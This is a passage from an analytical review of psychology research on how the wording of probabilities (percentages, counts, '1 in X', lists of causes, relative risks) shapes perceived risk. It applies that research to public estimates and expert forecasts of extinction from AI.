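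Yamagishi (1997) found a similar effect when people rated dangers. Participants saw death tolls for eleven causes, some out of 10,000 and some out of 100. They rated a cancer that killed 1,286 people in 10,000 as a greater risk than one that killed 24.14 in 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly (described in Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012, *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health*). Bonner and Newell (2008) found that cancer seemed a greater risk when described as killing 36,500 people a year than when described as killing 100 a day.

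If that result carries over to AI, Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day loses some force by counting in days, because the same estimate written as 600,000 deaths a year has a much larger numerator. But crashing planes are easier to picture than a six-digit number, and Bonner and Newell compared only plain death counts, so their result doesn't show which version would have more force.

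Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2009) criticised the evidence for ratio bias in *The Ratio Bias Phenomenon*. They objected that experimenters had often told participants to follow their gut feeling, and had offered prizes so small that choosing the worse urn cost less than five cents on average. Most studies also could not separate a real preference from carelessness. The exception was Dale and colleagues (2007), who included choices in which the large urn was better. Their participants chose a worse large urn about 41% of the time and a worse small urn 25% of the time, which suggests that much of the apparent bias was noise.

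Lefebvre and colleagues ran two experiments. In Rotterdam, 166 students chose between a small urn with a 1 in 10 chance and a series of large urns, whose odds started at 10 in 100 and got steadily worse. When the odds were equal, 68% picked the large urn, and 23% still picked it at 9 in 100, well below the 54% to 61% in the original study. A prize of €80 for some of the students made no significant difference. In Lyon, 78 engineering and business students made 25 choices in random order, all with a chance of winning real money. They picked the large urn 47% of the time when the odds were equal. They picked it 7% of the time when it was worse, and picked the small urn 10% of the time when that was worse, so their errors no longer showed a bias toward the large urn.

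The three economists concluded that the policy relevance of ratio bias is "doubtful at best", but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that people who are good with numbers and have money at stake mostly avoid the mistake. Their 78 subjects were engineering and business students, who are among the people least likely to make it. The experiment also found no bias in a test closer to real warnings, in which each student saw a risk in only one of three forms, but about 26 students per form is too few to rule out a modest effect. Someone who hears a statistic about AI on the news earns nothing for reading it correctly, so their situation is more like the one in Yamagishi's study than the one in Lyon.

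### Forgetting the total

Denominator neglect is the tendency to focus on the number of cases and give too little weight to the total they come from. It is a likely cause of ratio bias, and it misleads readers more when they have to compare risks with different totals. Garcia-Retamero and Galesic tested this on national samples of 513 Americans and 534 Germans, in a study that Garcia-Retamero and colleagues review. They described an invented heart drug called Estatin. Of 100 patients who took it, 5 died of a heart attack, compared with 80 of the 800 who did not. The death rates are 5% and 10%, so the drug halves the risk. Anyone who compares only the deaths, 5 against 80, will think it cuts the risk by 94%.

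Participants estimated how many of 1,000 patients would die with and without the drug, and the researchers calculated the reduction those answers implied. In the less numerate half of the sample, 71% overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of the more numerate half. The researchers then reversed the group sizes, so that 40 of 800 treated patients died and 10 of 100 untreated ones. The drug's benefit was the same, but 67% of the less numerate half underestimated it, compared with 19% of the more numerate half.

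The reversal is the best evidence that people were ignoring the totals, since general confusion would not make the errors switch direction. General confusion was also common. When the two groups were the same size, so the totals didn't matter, 56% of the less numerate half still answered incorrectly, compared with 6% of the more numerate half.

Some participants also saw icon arrays, which are grids of small circles, one per patient, with the deaths filled in. When group sizes differed, the arrays cut the share of wrong answers from 74% to 42% among the less numerate and from 26% to 15% among the more numerate. A second study, of 96 Polish immigrants in Britain, found that denominator neglect was worse when they read the figures in English rather than Polish. Warnings about AI circulate largely in English, often among people who learned it as a second language.

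Icon arrays are of little use for the risks that AI campaigners quote. Freeman and colleagues point out that very small probabilities need impractically large grids. An array for 1 in 100 million would cover 100 square metres at one icon per square millimetre. Grid size can also bias readers. Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau describe an experiment by Galesic and colleagues in which the same risk looked more serious in a grid of 1,000 icons than in one of 100.

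Noetel's figure of five crashes a day has no denominator, so a listener who hears only that figure isn't given a total to neglect. It represents about 1,650 deaths a day among 8.2 billion people, or a chance of about 1 in 5 million per person per day. The two descriptions are equally correct.

### The one in "1 in X"

Pighin and colleagues reported in 2011 that "1 in 12" sounds worse to people than "10 in 120", the opposite of what ratio bias implies. Psychologists call this the 1-in-X effect, and later work has mostly confirmed it. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, reviewed experiments on health information published up to 2020. Of 22 findings that compared 1-in-X with percentages or with counts out of 100, 1,000 and so on, 16 showed higher perceived risk or more worry for 1-in-X and 6 did not. The reviewers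 rated this evidence as strong. They also found at least moderate evidence that 1-in-X affects health behavior or intentions, which they found for only two other formats, anecdotes and framing in terms of gains or losses.

The effect is real but may be small. Sirota and colleagues pooled the experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis and called it "a smaller-than-you-think phenomenon" in their title.

The 1-in-X effect also appears outside medicine. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* (2024) reports an experiment with 534 people in which one group read about a rise in immigration as a percentage and the other read about the same rise in the 1-in-X format. The rise seemed high or very high to 54.1% of the first group and 76.5% of the second. Immigration is more like AI than side effects are, because it is a public question on which many people already have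 a view.

Freeman and colleagues' British survey lets us compare the two opposing effects in one experiment. They randomly assigned people to read a personal risk of dying from COVID-19 as a percentage, "x in 100", "x in 1,000" or "1 in x", and to rate it on a slider from very low to very high. People rated a small risk lowest when it was written as a percentage. Ratings were 11 points higher for "x in 100", 13 points higher for "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher for "1 in x". Raising the total from 100 to 1,000 added two points, as ratio bias would suggest, and switching to "1 in x" added another 17. The gap may be this large because the other formats become awkward for such small risks, with 0.01% becoming "0.01 in 100". Some people who saw a percentage may also have moved the slider to that percentage of its length, a concern the researchers raised.

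The two effects may seem to conflict partly because researchers test them differently. In most ratio-bias studies, people see both versions side by side and choose between them, which draws attention to the bigger numerator. A warning usually comes in a single version, so the evidence for the 1-in-X effect is the better guide to how people read warnings.

The evidence is less clear on whether people perceive percentages and counts differently. Ancker and colleagues rated the evidence for no difference as strong, based on six findings. Freeman and colleagues found a difference, as did the 2026 experiments in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, where people thought side effects more likely after reading a count than after reading a percentage in three of four scenarios. But *From numerical to empathy*, a 2025 experiment on how patients and doctors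 communicate, found that percentages produced higher estimates than "x in 100" when the event was improbable. Any difference is probably small and dependent on the setting. The 2026 experiments were also limited by an answer scale that accepted only whole percentages. Someone who had read that the risk was 0.01% had to choose between 0% and 1%, which is a hundred times too high.

The same 2025 experiment found that the "1 in x" format raised estimates of small probabilities and lowered estimates of large ones. If that holds up, the format could weaken comparisons between a large risk and a small one. For example, if a campaigner says that the risk from AI is 1 in 10 and that society accepts a risk of 1 in 100 million, the format probably makes the accepted risk feel bigger than it is, and it may do little to the AI risk or even make it feel smaller. The gap between the two would then feel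 smaller than the real factor of ten million.

### Listing the ways it could happen

People who warn about AI often list several routes to disaster, such as engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control. *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) found that listing the causes of an outcome makes it seem less likely when the list includes the probability of each cause. Psychologists had long believed that such lists make an outcome seem more likely, because each cause is another reminder that it could happen.

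In the first experiment, everyone read that people had a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes a new infection. One group read about a single type of flea, a second about seven types with no further numbers, and a third about the same seven types with a probability for each, adding up to 58%. Participants rated how likely the infection was on a slider that showed no numbers but was scored from 0 to 100. The average rating was 56 for the single type, 61 for the seven types without separate probabilities, and 48 for the seven types with them.

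Adding a tiny probability to a large one can make people judge an outcome less likely. Participants who read that a drug caused headaches in 70% of people through one protein and in another 0.001% through a second thought a headache less likely than participants who read only about the 70%. The pattern also holds for good outcomes, such as a spice boosting the immune system, so it isn't wishful thinking. Karmarkar and Kupor suggest that each low number makes people think about how unlikely the outcome is, and that people combine those thoughts in a way that is closer to averaging than adding.

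Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalyzed the original data in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that most people had judged the total more or less correctly, but a minority had given extremely low answers that pulled the mean down. When Ingendahl and colleagues repeated the flea experiment and asked people to explain their answers, some had averaged the seven probabilities, which gives about 8%. Participants who mentioned the 58% showed no effect. Adding a pie chart shrank the effect to about a third of its size, and having participants first do a practice sum about car ownership removed it.

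In other scenarios these remedies only reduced the effect. One scenario listed 21 ways a lack of vitamin B12 could harm the immune system, with probabilities from 2% to 8% and no total. Its effect was among the largest in the paper and remained large with a pie chart. Of roughly 200 people who saw the list, eight worked out that the total was 96%.

Lists of AI risks resemble the vitamin scenario more than the flea one. The Delphi panel, for example, gave each of its 24 kinds of risk a separate probability, but the kinds overlap, so readers can't simply add the figures. A reader who averages them will get about 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem by asking its forecasters for one overall probability of an AI catastrophe.

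A list without numbers should help the campaigner, as the seven named fleas did, but it may not. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that describing an event in detail can often make it seem less likely, especially when people already have those details in mind. The extra detail makes the event harder to take in, and people take that difficulty as a sign that it is unlikely. An audience that has heard the standard AI scenarios many times may therefore respond less to another list of them than an audience new to them.

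### One risk of 1%, five ways

The table applies these findings to a 1% risk. Each row describes how a reader would react if the effect carried over from the original experiments.

| The risk as written | Expected reaction | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | The mildest of the five, except perhaps for the list of causes | Freeman and colleagues found percentages lowest; Ancker and colleagues found them no different from counts |
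| 1 in 100 | More alarm than "1%" or "10 in 1,000", because of the 1-in-X effect | Strong, though the effect may be modest |
| 10 in 1,000 | More alarm than "1 in 100" if ratio bias dominates, and less if the 1-in-X effect does | Favours the 1-in-X effect when people see one version at a time |
| 10,000 in 1,000,000 | More alarm than "10 in 1,000", mainly among less numerate readers who neglect the denominator | Yamagishi's ratings support it; the Lyon experiment does not |
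| Five causes, each with a chance of 0.2% | Less alarm than "1%", because some readers average and arrive at 0.2% | Repeated by a second team; a minority of readers produces most of it |

One complication with the second row is that "1 in 100" is both a "1 in X" and an "X in 100". Researchers can compare the two formats at 8%, which is about 1 in 12 or 8 in 100, but at 1% the formats are identical, so the 1-in-X effect may be weaker there than the general evidence implies.

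A campaigner who wanted the most alarm would choose the second or fourth version, and a company that wanted the least would choose the fifth. No version is neutral, so the choice is harder for someone who only wants readers to understand the risk. Freeman and colleagues gave the percentage first and added a count out of 10,000, so that a version that sounds low and one that sounds high would balance each other.

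Most of these effects shift ratings too little to matter much when the choice is between 1% and 0.0001%, though they matter more when it is between 1% and 2%. Disputes about AI risk are mostly between estimates several orders of magnitude apart, and wording alone is unlikely to close a gap that large. Wording also affects the estimates people give. When Freeman and colleagues asked for the chance that a described person would die of COVID-19, the answers differed depending on whether people had to reply with a percentage, a number out of 100 or a number out of 1,000. Surveys about extinction from AI have had the same problem.

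### Counting something that happens once

Guides to writing about health recommend counts because a count makes clear who is at risk. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, written for developers of patient decision aids, recommends writing "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" rather than "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". The second sentence doesn't identify the group the 10% applies to. A patient who reads that 10 in 1,000 people with her condition suffer a side effect can picture that group and ask whether she resembles the people in it.

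There is only one human species, and it either survives the century or does not, so extinction has no group of 1,000 cases to count. Someone who hears that the risk of extinction from AI is "10 in 1,000" therefore has to decide what the 1,000 refers to, and there are at least three possibilities.

Readers can easily misread the 1,000 in "a 10 in 1,000 chance of human extinction from AI" as 1,000 people, because that is what it means in almost every health statistic. If AI killed 10 people in every 1,000, about 82 million would die and more than eight billion would live. That equals the expected deaths from a 1% chance of extinction, but humanity would recover.

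The thousand could also be possible futures, ten of which end in extinction. This version at least describes the right kind of event, and some people may find it easier to picture than a percentage. But medical counts come from observed patients, and nobody has observed these futures. The count expresses a degree of belief, which listeners who know the format from medicine may mistake for data.

Forecasts are the third candidate. A good forecaster who gives 1% to each of a thousand separate events should see about ten of them happen, and researchers can check this against the record. Superforecasters earned their name in roughly this way. The count measures how reliable the forecaster is, but the record comes from settled questions about elections, prices and wars. Gold and other critics of p(doom) disagree with the people who quote such estimates about how far that record applies to an unprecedented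 event.

A 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction doesn't refer to a real group of a thousand, which also weakens the case for applying the format effects to AI. One plausible explanation of the 1-in-X effect is that readers imagine themselves as the one. A patient can be the one in 12 who falls ill, but an extinction either kills everyone or doesn't happen. Urn experiments have the same limitation, since they use real balls that a person can count and repeatedly draw. This objection applies least to the unlikelihood effect, which depends on how people combine several probabilities and doesn't require them to picture a group.

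For a single event, a percentage with a deadline is harder to misread than a count. "A 1% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050" mentions no group that a reader could mistake for the victims. A writer who prefers a count can say what is being counted, for example "of every 1,000 things that forecasters consider this likely, about ten happen".

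## How stable are people's own estimates of AI extinction?

Someone who hears that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone may be alarmed or reassured, depending on their prior estimate. The best evidence on how firmly people hold such estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Alongside it, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates who were not taking part, and later asked people from the same sample again in a different way.

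### Two answers from one sample

The institute recruited the graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The graduates came largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. They first gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, from any cause and from AI alone.

In the follow-up, the institute showed respondents ten events with known probabilities, such as a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over a lifetime (about 1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

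| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times, or 5.9 orders of magnitude |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times, or 5.8 orders of magnitude |

These gaps are as wide as the multipliers that campaigners use. Noetel puts the risk of dying on one flight at 1 in 30 million, the same as the graduates' 1-in-X answer for AI extinction by 2100. Their percentage answer, 2%, equals the risk from 600,000 flights. The two answers also fall on opposite sides of Russell's limits. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, a 2% risk is 26,000 times his looser limit of 1 in 100 million a year, while a risk of 1 in 30 million is less than half his stricter limit of 1 in a billion a year.

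The share of the danger that respondents attributed to AI changed much less. The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for the total danger in the percentage survey and 50% in the 1-in-X survey. Dividing one median by another is a crude measure, but it suggests that people may have a steadier sense of how two dangers compare than of how large either is.

### Why the answers moved

One explanation is that asking for a percentage raises people's answers. People mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election odds, where nearly all the figures are between 1 and 99. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may say 1% or 2% because those are the smallest percentages they ever use. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave an example in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said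 a *New York Times* journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said that she had to be an optimist, and put it at about 15%.

People answering in percentages can also write 0%, which is impossible in the "1 in X" format. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) found that 7 of 163 forecasters in the tournament's data had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Some were presumably rounding. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

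Another explanation is that the examples pulled answers down through anchoring, the tendency to give a number close to one you have just seen. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute later removed the rarest examples from the list and asked again, several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. He wasn't sure whether they were badly calibrated or just trying to say that the risk was very low.

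Copying the examples doesn't explain every answer. At least half of the respondents in the main follow-up put extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million or lower, at most a third of the chance that a newborn becomes president. Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. When Karger told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. One good guess proves little, but it shows that examples can inform people as well as mislead them.

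The simplest explanation is that many people have no settled estimate to report. They believe extinction is very unlikely and put a number on that belief only when a researcher asks. Karger suspects that people who give low probabilities often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. Morris, who worked with the institute to set out its research plans in 2023, says people usually treat a very unlikely event as if its probability were zero but give it too much weight when asked to think about it, so the question itself alters the estimate. If people have no settled estimate, both percentages and examples should strongly influence their answers.

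Neither median looks like a considered belief. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the result is suspect when the chance that the argument is wrong is much larger than the probability it produces. Suppose someone's argument puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million, but they see a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong and would put the risk at 1% if it is. Their overall estimate is 0.999 × 1/30,000,000 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times higher than the argument alone implies. Few of the graduates can have been sure enough of their reasoning to keep an estimate of 1 in 30 million. The 2% median may be wrong too, since Khan's 15% shows how easily a percentage can overstate someone's worry.

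The 1-in-X effect may also have contributed, because people expressing the same mild concern will choose a smaller probability in the format that sounds worse. But the effect is far too small to explain a 600,000-fold drop, and Freeman and colleagues saw signs that it weakens as X grows.

### A test that could separate the explanations

The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from its results which change moved the answers. The order of the surveys is also a problem because respondents gave percentages first, and some may have inferred that their first answer was too high when researchers returned to them with a list of rare events.

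A better experiment would randomly assign people to four groups and have each person answer only once. The institute has already run versions of the conditions in the first and last rows below.

| Answer format | Examples shown | Expected AI median if percentages pull answers up | Expected AI median if rare examples pull answers down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage | None | About 2% | About 2% |
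| Percentage | Ten, some very rare | About 2% | Far below 2% |
| 1 in X | None | Far below 2% | About 2% |
| 1 in X | Ten, some very rare | Far below 2% | Far below 2% |

If both explanations are partly right, the two middle groups would fall in between. The examples would also have to match the answer format, so that the percentage group reads that lightning kills 0.0003% of people. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) proposed this version.

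Four groups still wouldn't show whether people have a settled estimate. To test that, researchers could give some people a list of answers that stops at 1 in 1,000 and others a list that goes down to 1 in 10 million, then ask everyone the same question again a month later. If answers depend on the list, and the same person's answer changes by several orders of magnitude over the month, people don't have much of a settled estimate.

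None of this would show which format brings people closer to the truth, since nobody knows the true probability of extinction from AI. Karger's solution is to test the formats on questions with known answers, such as the chance of dying from lightning or a falling fridge, and see which produces the most accurate replies. He concedes that the AI extinction question has no known answer, and suggests working up to it through intermediate cases, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now.

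*End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, compared two answer formats without adding examples. Some people gave the chance of an avalanche as a percentage, and others gave the number of avalanches per 100 slopes or days. In some cases, the counts were lower on average than the percentages. But both formats have the same practical floor, so the study couldn't have revealed a drop of several orders of magnitude even if people's beliefs allowed one. The answer format also mattered in a poll about AI by the research group AI Impacts.

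### Four months of argument

The graduates had spent little time on the question. The tournament participants spent months on it, and their estimates were much harder to change, at least by argument.

Williams counts 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. About 500 people had applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert. Karger calls it a convenience sample because the experts were those willing to spend four months on a forecasting project. The participants were also atypical in that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on extinction risks.

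Participants first made forecasts in private, then debated in teams on an online platform. The institute paid the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. It also set aside money to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030 on questions that would be settled soon. The answers to long-run questions, such as those about 2100, would come too late to reward accuracy, so the institute paid people to predict the other participants' answers.

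According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert's final estimates were a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster's were 1% and 9%. Among individual risks, the groups were furthest apart in percentage points on AI. Specialists in AI put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The graduates' estimates fell between those of the two groups on both extinction questions.

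In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (*International Journal of Forecasting*), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that neither group had materially changed the other's views. The specialists' median estimate for AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, moving away from the specialists' estimate. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the specialists' median was still 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change, because the participants influenced one another, which undermines the usual statistical tests, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

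Some of the debates explain why so little changed. Karger saw exchanges in which an expert cited the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Other exchanges went better, when one side pointed out a fact that the other had missed. Several participants later complained that written comments, often a week apart, were a poor way to argue about something so complicated.

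Long discussion did little to bring estimates together. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people, split between a worried group that put extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group that put it at 0.1%. They spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks that by the end they understood each other's arguments. They also looked for events before 2030 that ought to change their minds, but the best single question they found would be expected to close the gap of about 25 points by only one point. The sceptics' low figure depended heavily on the deadline and the definition of disaster. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population together with a large drop in wellbeing, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%.

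Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will check the forecast for decades. In support of this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) groups the tournament's forecasts by how well people predicted one another's answers. The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

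One possible reason that forecasters with high estimates are worse at predicting other people's views is that people tend to assume others think as they do. If the scoring counts errors in percentage points, a forecaster at 32% who assumes this will miss the group median by a wide margin, while one at 0.001% will miss it by very little. High estimates would then go with worse predictions however well anyone reasoned, so the pattern may not mean that people who understand the other side's arguments end up less worried.

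### Do experts depend on the format too?

Argument roughly halved the specialists' median estimate for AI, while a new question cut the graduates' median by a factor of 600,000. It would be useful to know how the new question would affect the specialists' estimates, but as of September 2024, Karger said, the institute had not tried it on experts or superforecasters.

One of the institute's employees, commenting under the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be enormous. If a 1-in-X question lowered the specialists' answers by a single order of magnitude, their 3% would become 0.3%, below the superforecasters' figure. The wording of the question could therefore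 change the estimates by more than the gap between the two groups, which four months of debate failed to resolve.

In 2023, the institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters with good incentives can judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether their judgments are accurate in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. It also planned to try asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. In a reply headed *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a reader suggested that people could first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. The reader also suggested showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise. For example, someone who gives 1% for all biological threats and 0.8% for natural pandemics implies that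 natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk.

By the time of the interview, a team led by Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, had collected forecasts from a few hundred people in one such experiment. Some ways of asking produced more accurate answers about rare events than others, but Karger did not yet know whether the result would hold up in a larger sample. Until someone runs the test on specialists, we know only that experts give an estimate of 3% when asked for a percentage.

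### How "experts say 5%" sounds

A graduate who gave the median answer in both surveys might now read that experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 5%. That is two and a half times her first answer of 2%, but 1.5 million times her second, and the second comparison may lead her to conclude that either she has badly misjudged the danger or the experts are being irrational. Khan, who offered 15% as an optimist's figure, could reasonably take 5% as good news. Whether the message raises or lowers someone's estimate may therefore depend on how they last thought about the number.

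This complicates any experiment on AI warnings. Suppose a warning raises the median estimate modestly, from 2% in the control group to 3% among people who read it. With the 1-in-X question, the same warning might move the median from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 1,000, which is a 30,000-fold increase but a rise of only 0.1 percentage points. Researchers would call the warning weak or extraordinarily powerful depending on which result they reported.

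Asking people for their estimate before the warning, as the vaccine researchers did, has a drawback too. If many people have no estimate until someone asks, asking creates the estimate that the warning then appears to change. Researchers can check for this by asking only half of the participants beforehand and comparing the two groups' answers after the warning.

It is also unclear how much people's estimates affect which policies they support. Karger thinks that groups who disagree about the risk by an order of magnitude might still agree on a policy such as making AI developers legally liable for harm. He doesn't know whether support for policies changes with the way researchers ask for the probability. If it doesn't, a campaigner could raise someone's estimate a thousandfold without changing which policies that person supports.

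Ratio claims about AI risk compare it with low probabilities, such as Noetel's figure for the risk of a flight or Russell's limit for extinction. The institute showed its respondents similar numbers just before their estimates fell sharply. If those examples caused the drop, a comparison meant to make AI sound dangerous could also lower the listener's own estimate of the danger.

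## Does comparison with an accepted risk change judgment?

The Forecasting Research Institute showed the graduates rare events without saying how AI compared, whereas a campaigner who says "4,000 times riskier than flying" also tells listeners whether to raise or lower their estimate of the risk. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested comparisons that include such a claim, mostly about medicines, household radiation and factory emissions, so applying any of their findings to AI is an inference.

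### One drug, three descriptions

Suppose that, within three years, 10 in 100 people who take nothing break a hip, compared with 5 in 100 who take an osteoporosis drug. *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, uses this example to show three correct ways to describe the same benefit. The drug cuts the risk by 50% (the relative reduction) or by 5 percentage points (the absolute reduction), and doctors have to treat 20 people to prevent one hip fracture (the number needed to treat).

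The reviewers pooled 35 studies that compared such formats. Relative reductions were more persuasive than absolute ones by 0.66 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.81). If the answers followed a bell curve, the average person who read the relative figure was more persuaded than about three-quarters of those who read the absolute one. Relative figures also made the benefit look larger, but that estimate was much less certain (0.41, interval 0.03 to 0.79), and they made almost no difference to understanding (0.02). The absolute reduction and the number needed to treat were about equally persuasive. Health professionals responded much as consumers did.

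Relative figures make harms look larger too. In *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, people decided whether to recommend a medication that doubled the risk of breast cancer. The share who recommended it fell by more than two-thirds when they read only that the risk doubled. It fell less when they read absolute figures and the risk was very low, because twice a very small risk is still very small. This is the closest medical parallel to an AI multiplier, which also applies a large factor to a small starting risk.

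*Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* suggests one reason why relative figures persuade. Dentists read about patients with gum disease, 4 in 100 of whom would lose several teeth without treatment. Treatment cut that risk by 25%, or by 50% with antibiotics. Many dentists concluded that 25 or 50 of every 100 patients would avoid losing teeth, when the right answers were 1 and 2. They had applied the percentage to all 100 patients instead of the 4 at risk. Most dentists who read absolute numbers also got the benefit wrong, so the format explains only part of the confusion.

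A listener can react to the 4,000 in "4,000 times riskier than flying" and forget the small number it multiplies, even though nobody could mistake 4,000 for a share of 100 patients. If listeners do this, the multiplier helps a campaigner most when the absolute risk sounds small, like the 1 in 14,000 a year that Noetel's figures imply for each person. It should add less to an estimate of 10%, which is already alarming.

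The pooled studies have two gaps that matter here. None of them measured what people went on to do, and none included policy makers.

### Giving a small number a meaning

Comparing two hazards can help people judge a number that means nothing to them on its own. *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Sandman and Slovic, 1988), a manual for chemical plant managers, notes that most people have a solid grasp of how long three feet is, but not of how risky a lifetime risk of 0.047 is.

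In experiments reported in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told laypeople how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant and tested whether laypeople could judge the relative safety of different plants. They also compared the plants with other risks, such as death in a car accident. They concluded that people can tell low probabilities apart only with fairly rich context, in particular comparison scenarios that sit at known points on the probability scale and evoke people's own feelings of risk.

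The researchers explain this with evaluability, a concept from the psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues. When people don't know what counts as high or low for a quantity, they find it hard to evaluate and give it little weight. For example, a driver who has crossed an icy mountain pass has a feeling for how dangerous that is. If she learns how often such a trip ends in death, and that the plant is ten times safer, she can also get a feeling for what the plant's number means.

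Flying meets only part of this requirement. It is familiar, and most people regard it as very safe, but few could put a number on its risk. People also feel differently about it, so someone who fears flying may find "4,000 times riskier" terrifying, while a relaxed passenger may take it to mean 4,000 times almost nothing.

### Normal, the limit and the ladder

Radon, a radioactive gas that comes from uranium in the ground, is a good test case because it is a serious risk that homeowners often ignore. In June 1993, researchers recruited homeowners in two American towns and mailed each of them one of three invented newspaper stories about homes where a test had found radiation. The homeowners had to imagine living in one of these homes, and 1,402 of them returned a questionnaire.

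In one story, the radiation was natural radon. In another, builders had illegally used sand from a nuclear waste site in the concrete foundations, and readers distrusted the state official in charge. In the third, the sand contained natural uranium and nobody had done anything wrong. Each homeowner then read a personal test result with one of several explanations. Some saw the chance of lung cancer, while others saw only how the result compared with normal outdoor radiation.

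Another group saw the cancer risk and a chart showing a ladder of radiation levels, the level at which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends action, and other causes of death such as stroke. A red arrow marked "YOUR LEVEL" pointed four-fifths of the way up the ladder for the radon homes and almost to the bottom for the others. The table gives average scores for two of the stories. The threat score is the sum of four answers about danger, likelihood, concern and fear, and the action score is the sum of four about spending money or moving house.

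| Story | Explanation of the test result | Threat (4 to 23) | Action (4 to 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radon | Cancer risk of 40 in 1,000 | 13.9 | 14.7 |
| Radon | Cancer risk of 400 in 1,000 | 16.2 | 16.0 |
| Radon | 20 times normal, with no cancer risk given | 16.5 | 15.8 |
| Radon | Cancer risk of 40 in 1,000, with the chart | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Nuclear waste | Cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 | 12.6 | 14.7 |
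| Nuclear waste | Cancer risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| Nuclear waste | 200 times below normal, with no cancer risk given | 10.9 | 12.2 |
| Nuclear waste | Cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, with the chart | 10.5 | 12.6 |

Comparison with normal changed people's judgments even when they weren't given a probability. "20 times normal" raised the threat score by 2.6 points over the 40-in-1,000 figure, slightly more than a tenfold increase in the cancer risk did. In the nuclear waste story, cutting the cancer risk to a tenth made no significant difference, but "200 times below normal" clearly reassured people. This is the best evidence that a multiplier can change the judgment of people who don't know the underlying risk.

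It is also a warning, because comparing a risk with the normal level doesn't show how dangerous the normal level is. Twenty times a harmless level may still be harmless, and a small addition to a harmful level may be worth avoiding. Readers seemed to notice this gap, since they rated this explanation the least clear of the four, at 3.1 on a four-point scale compared with 3.5 for the chart.

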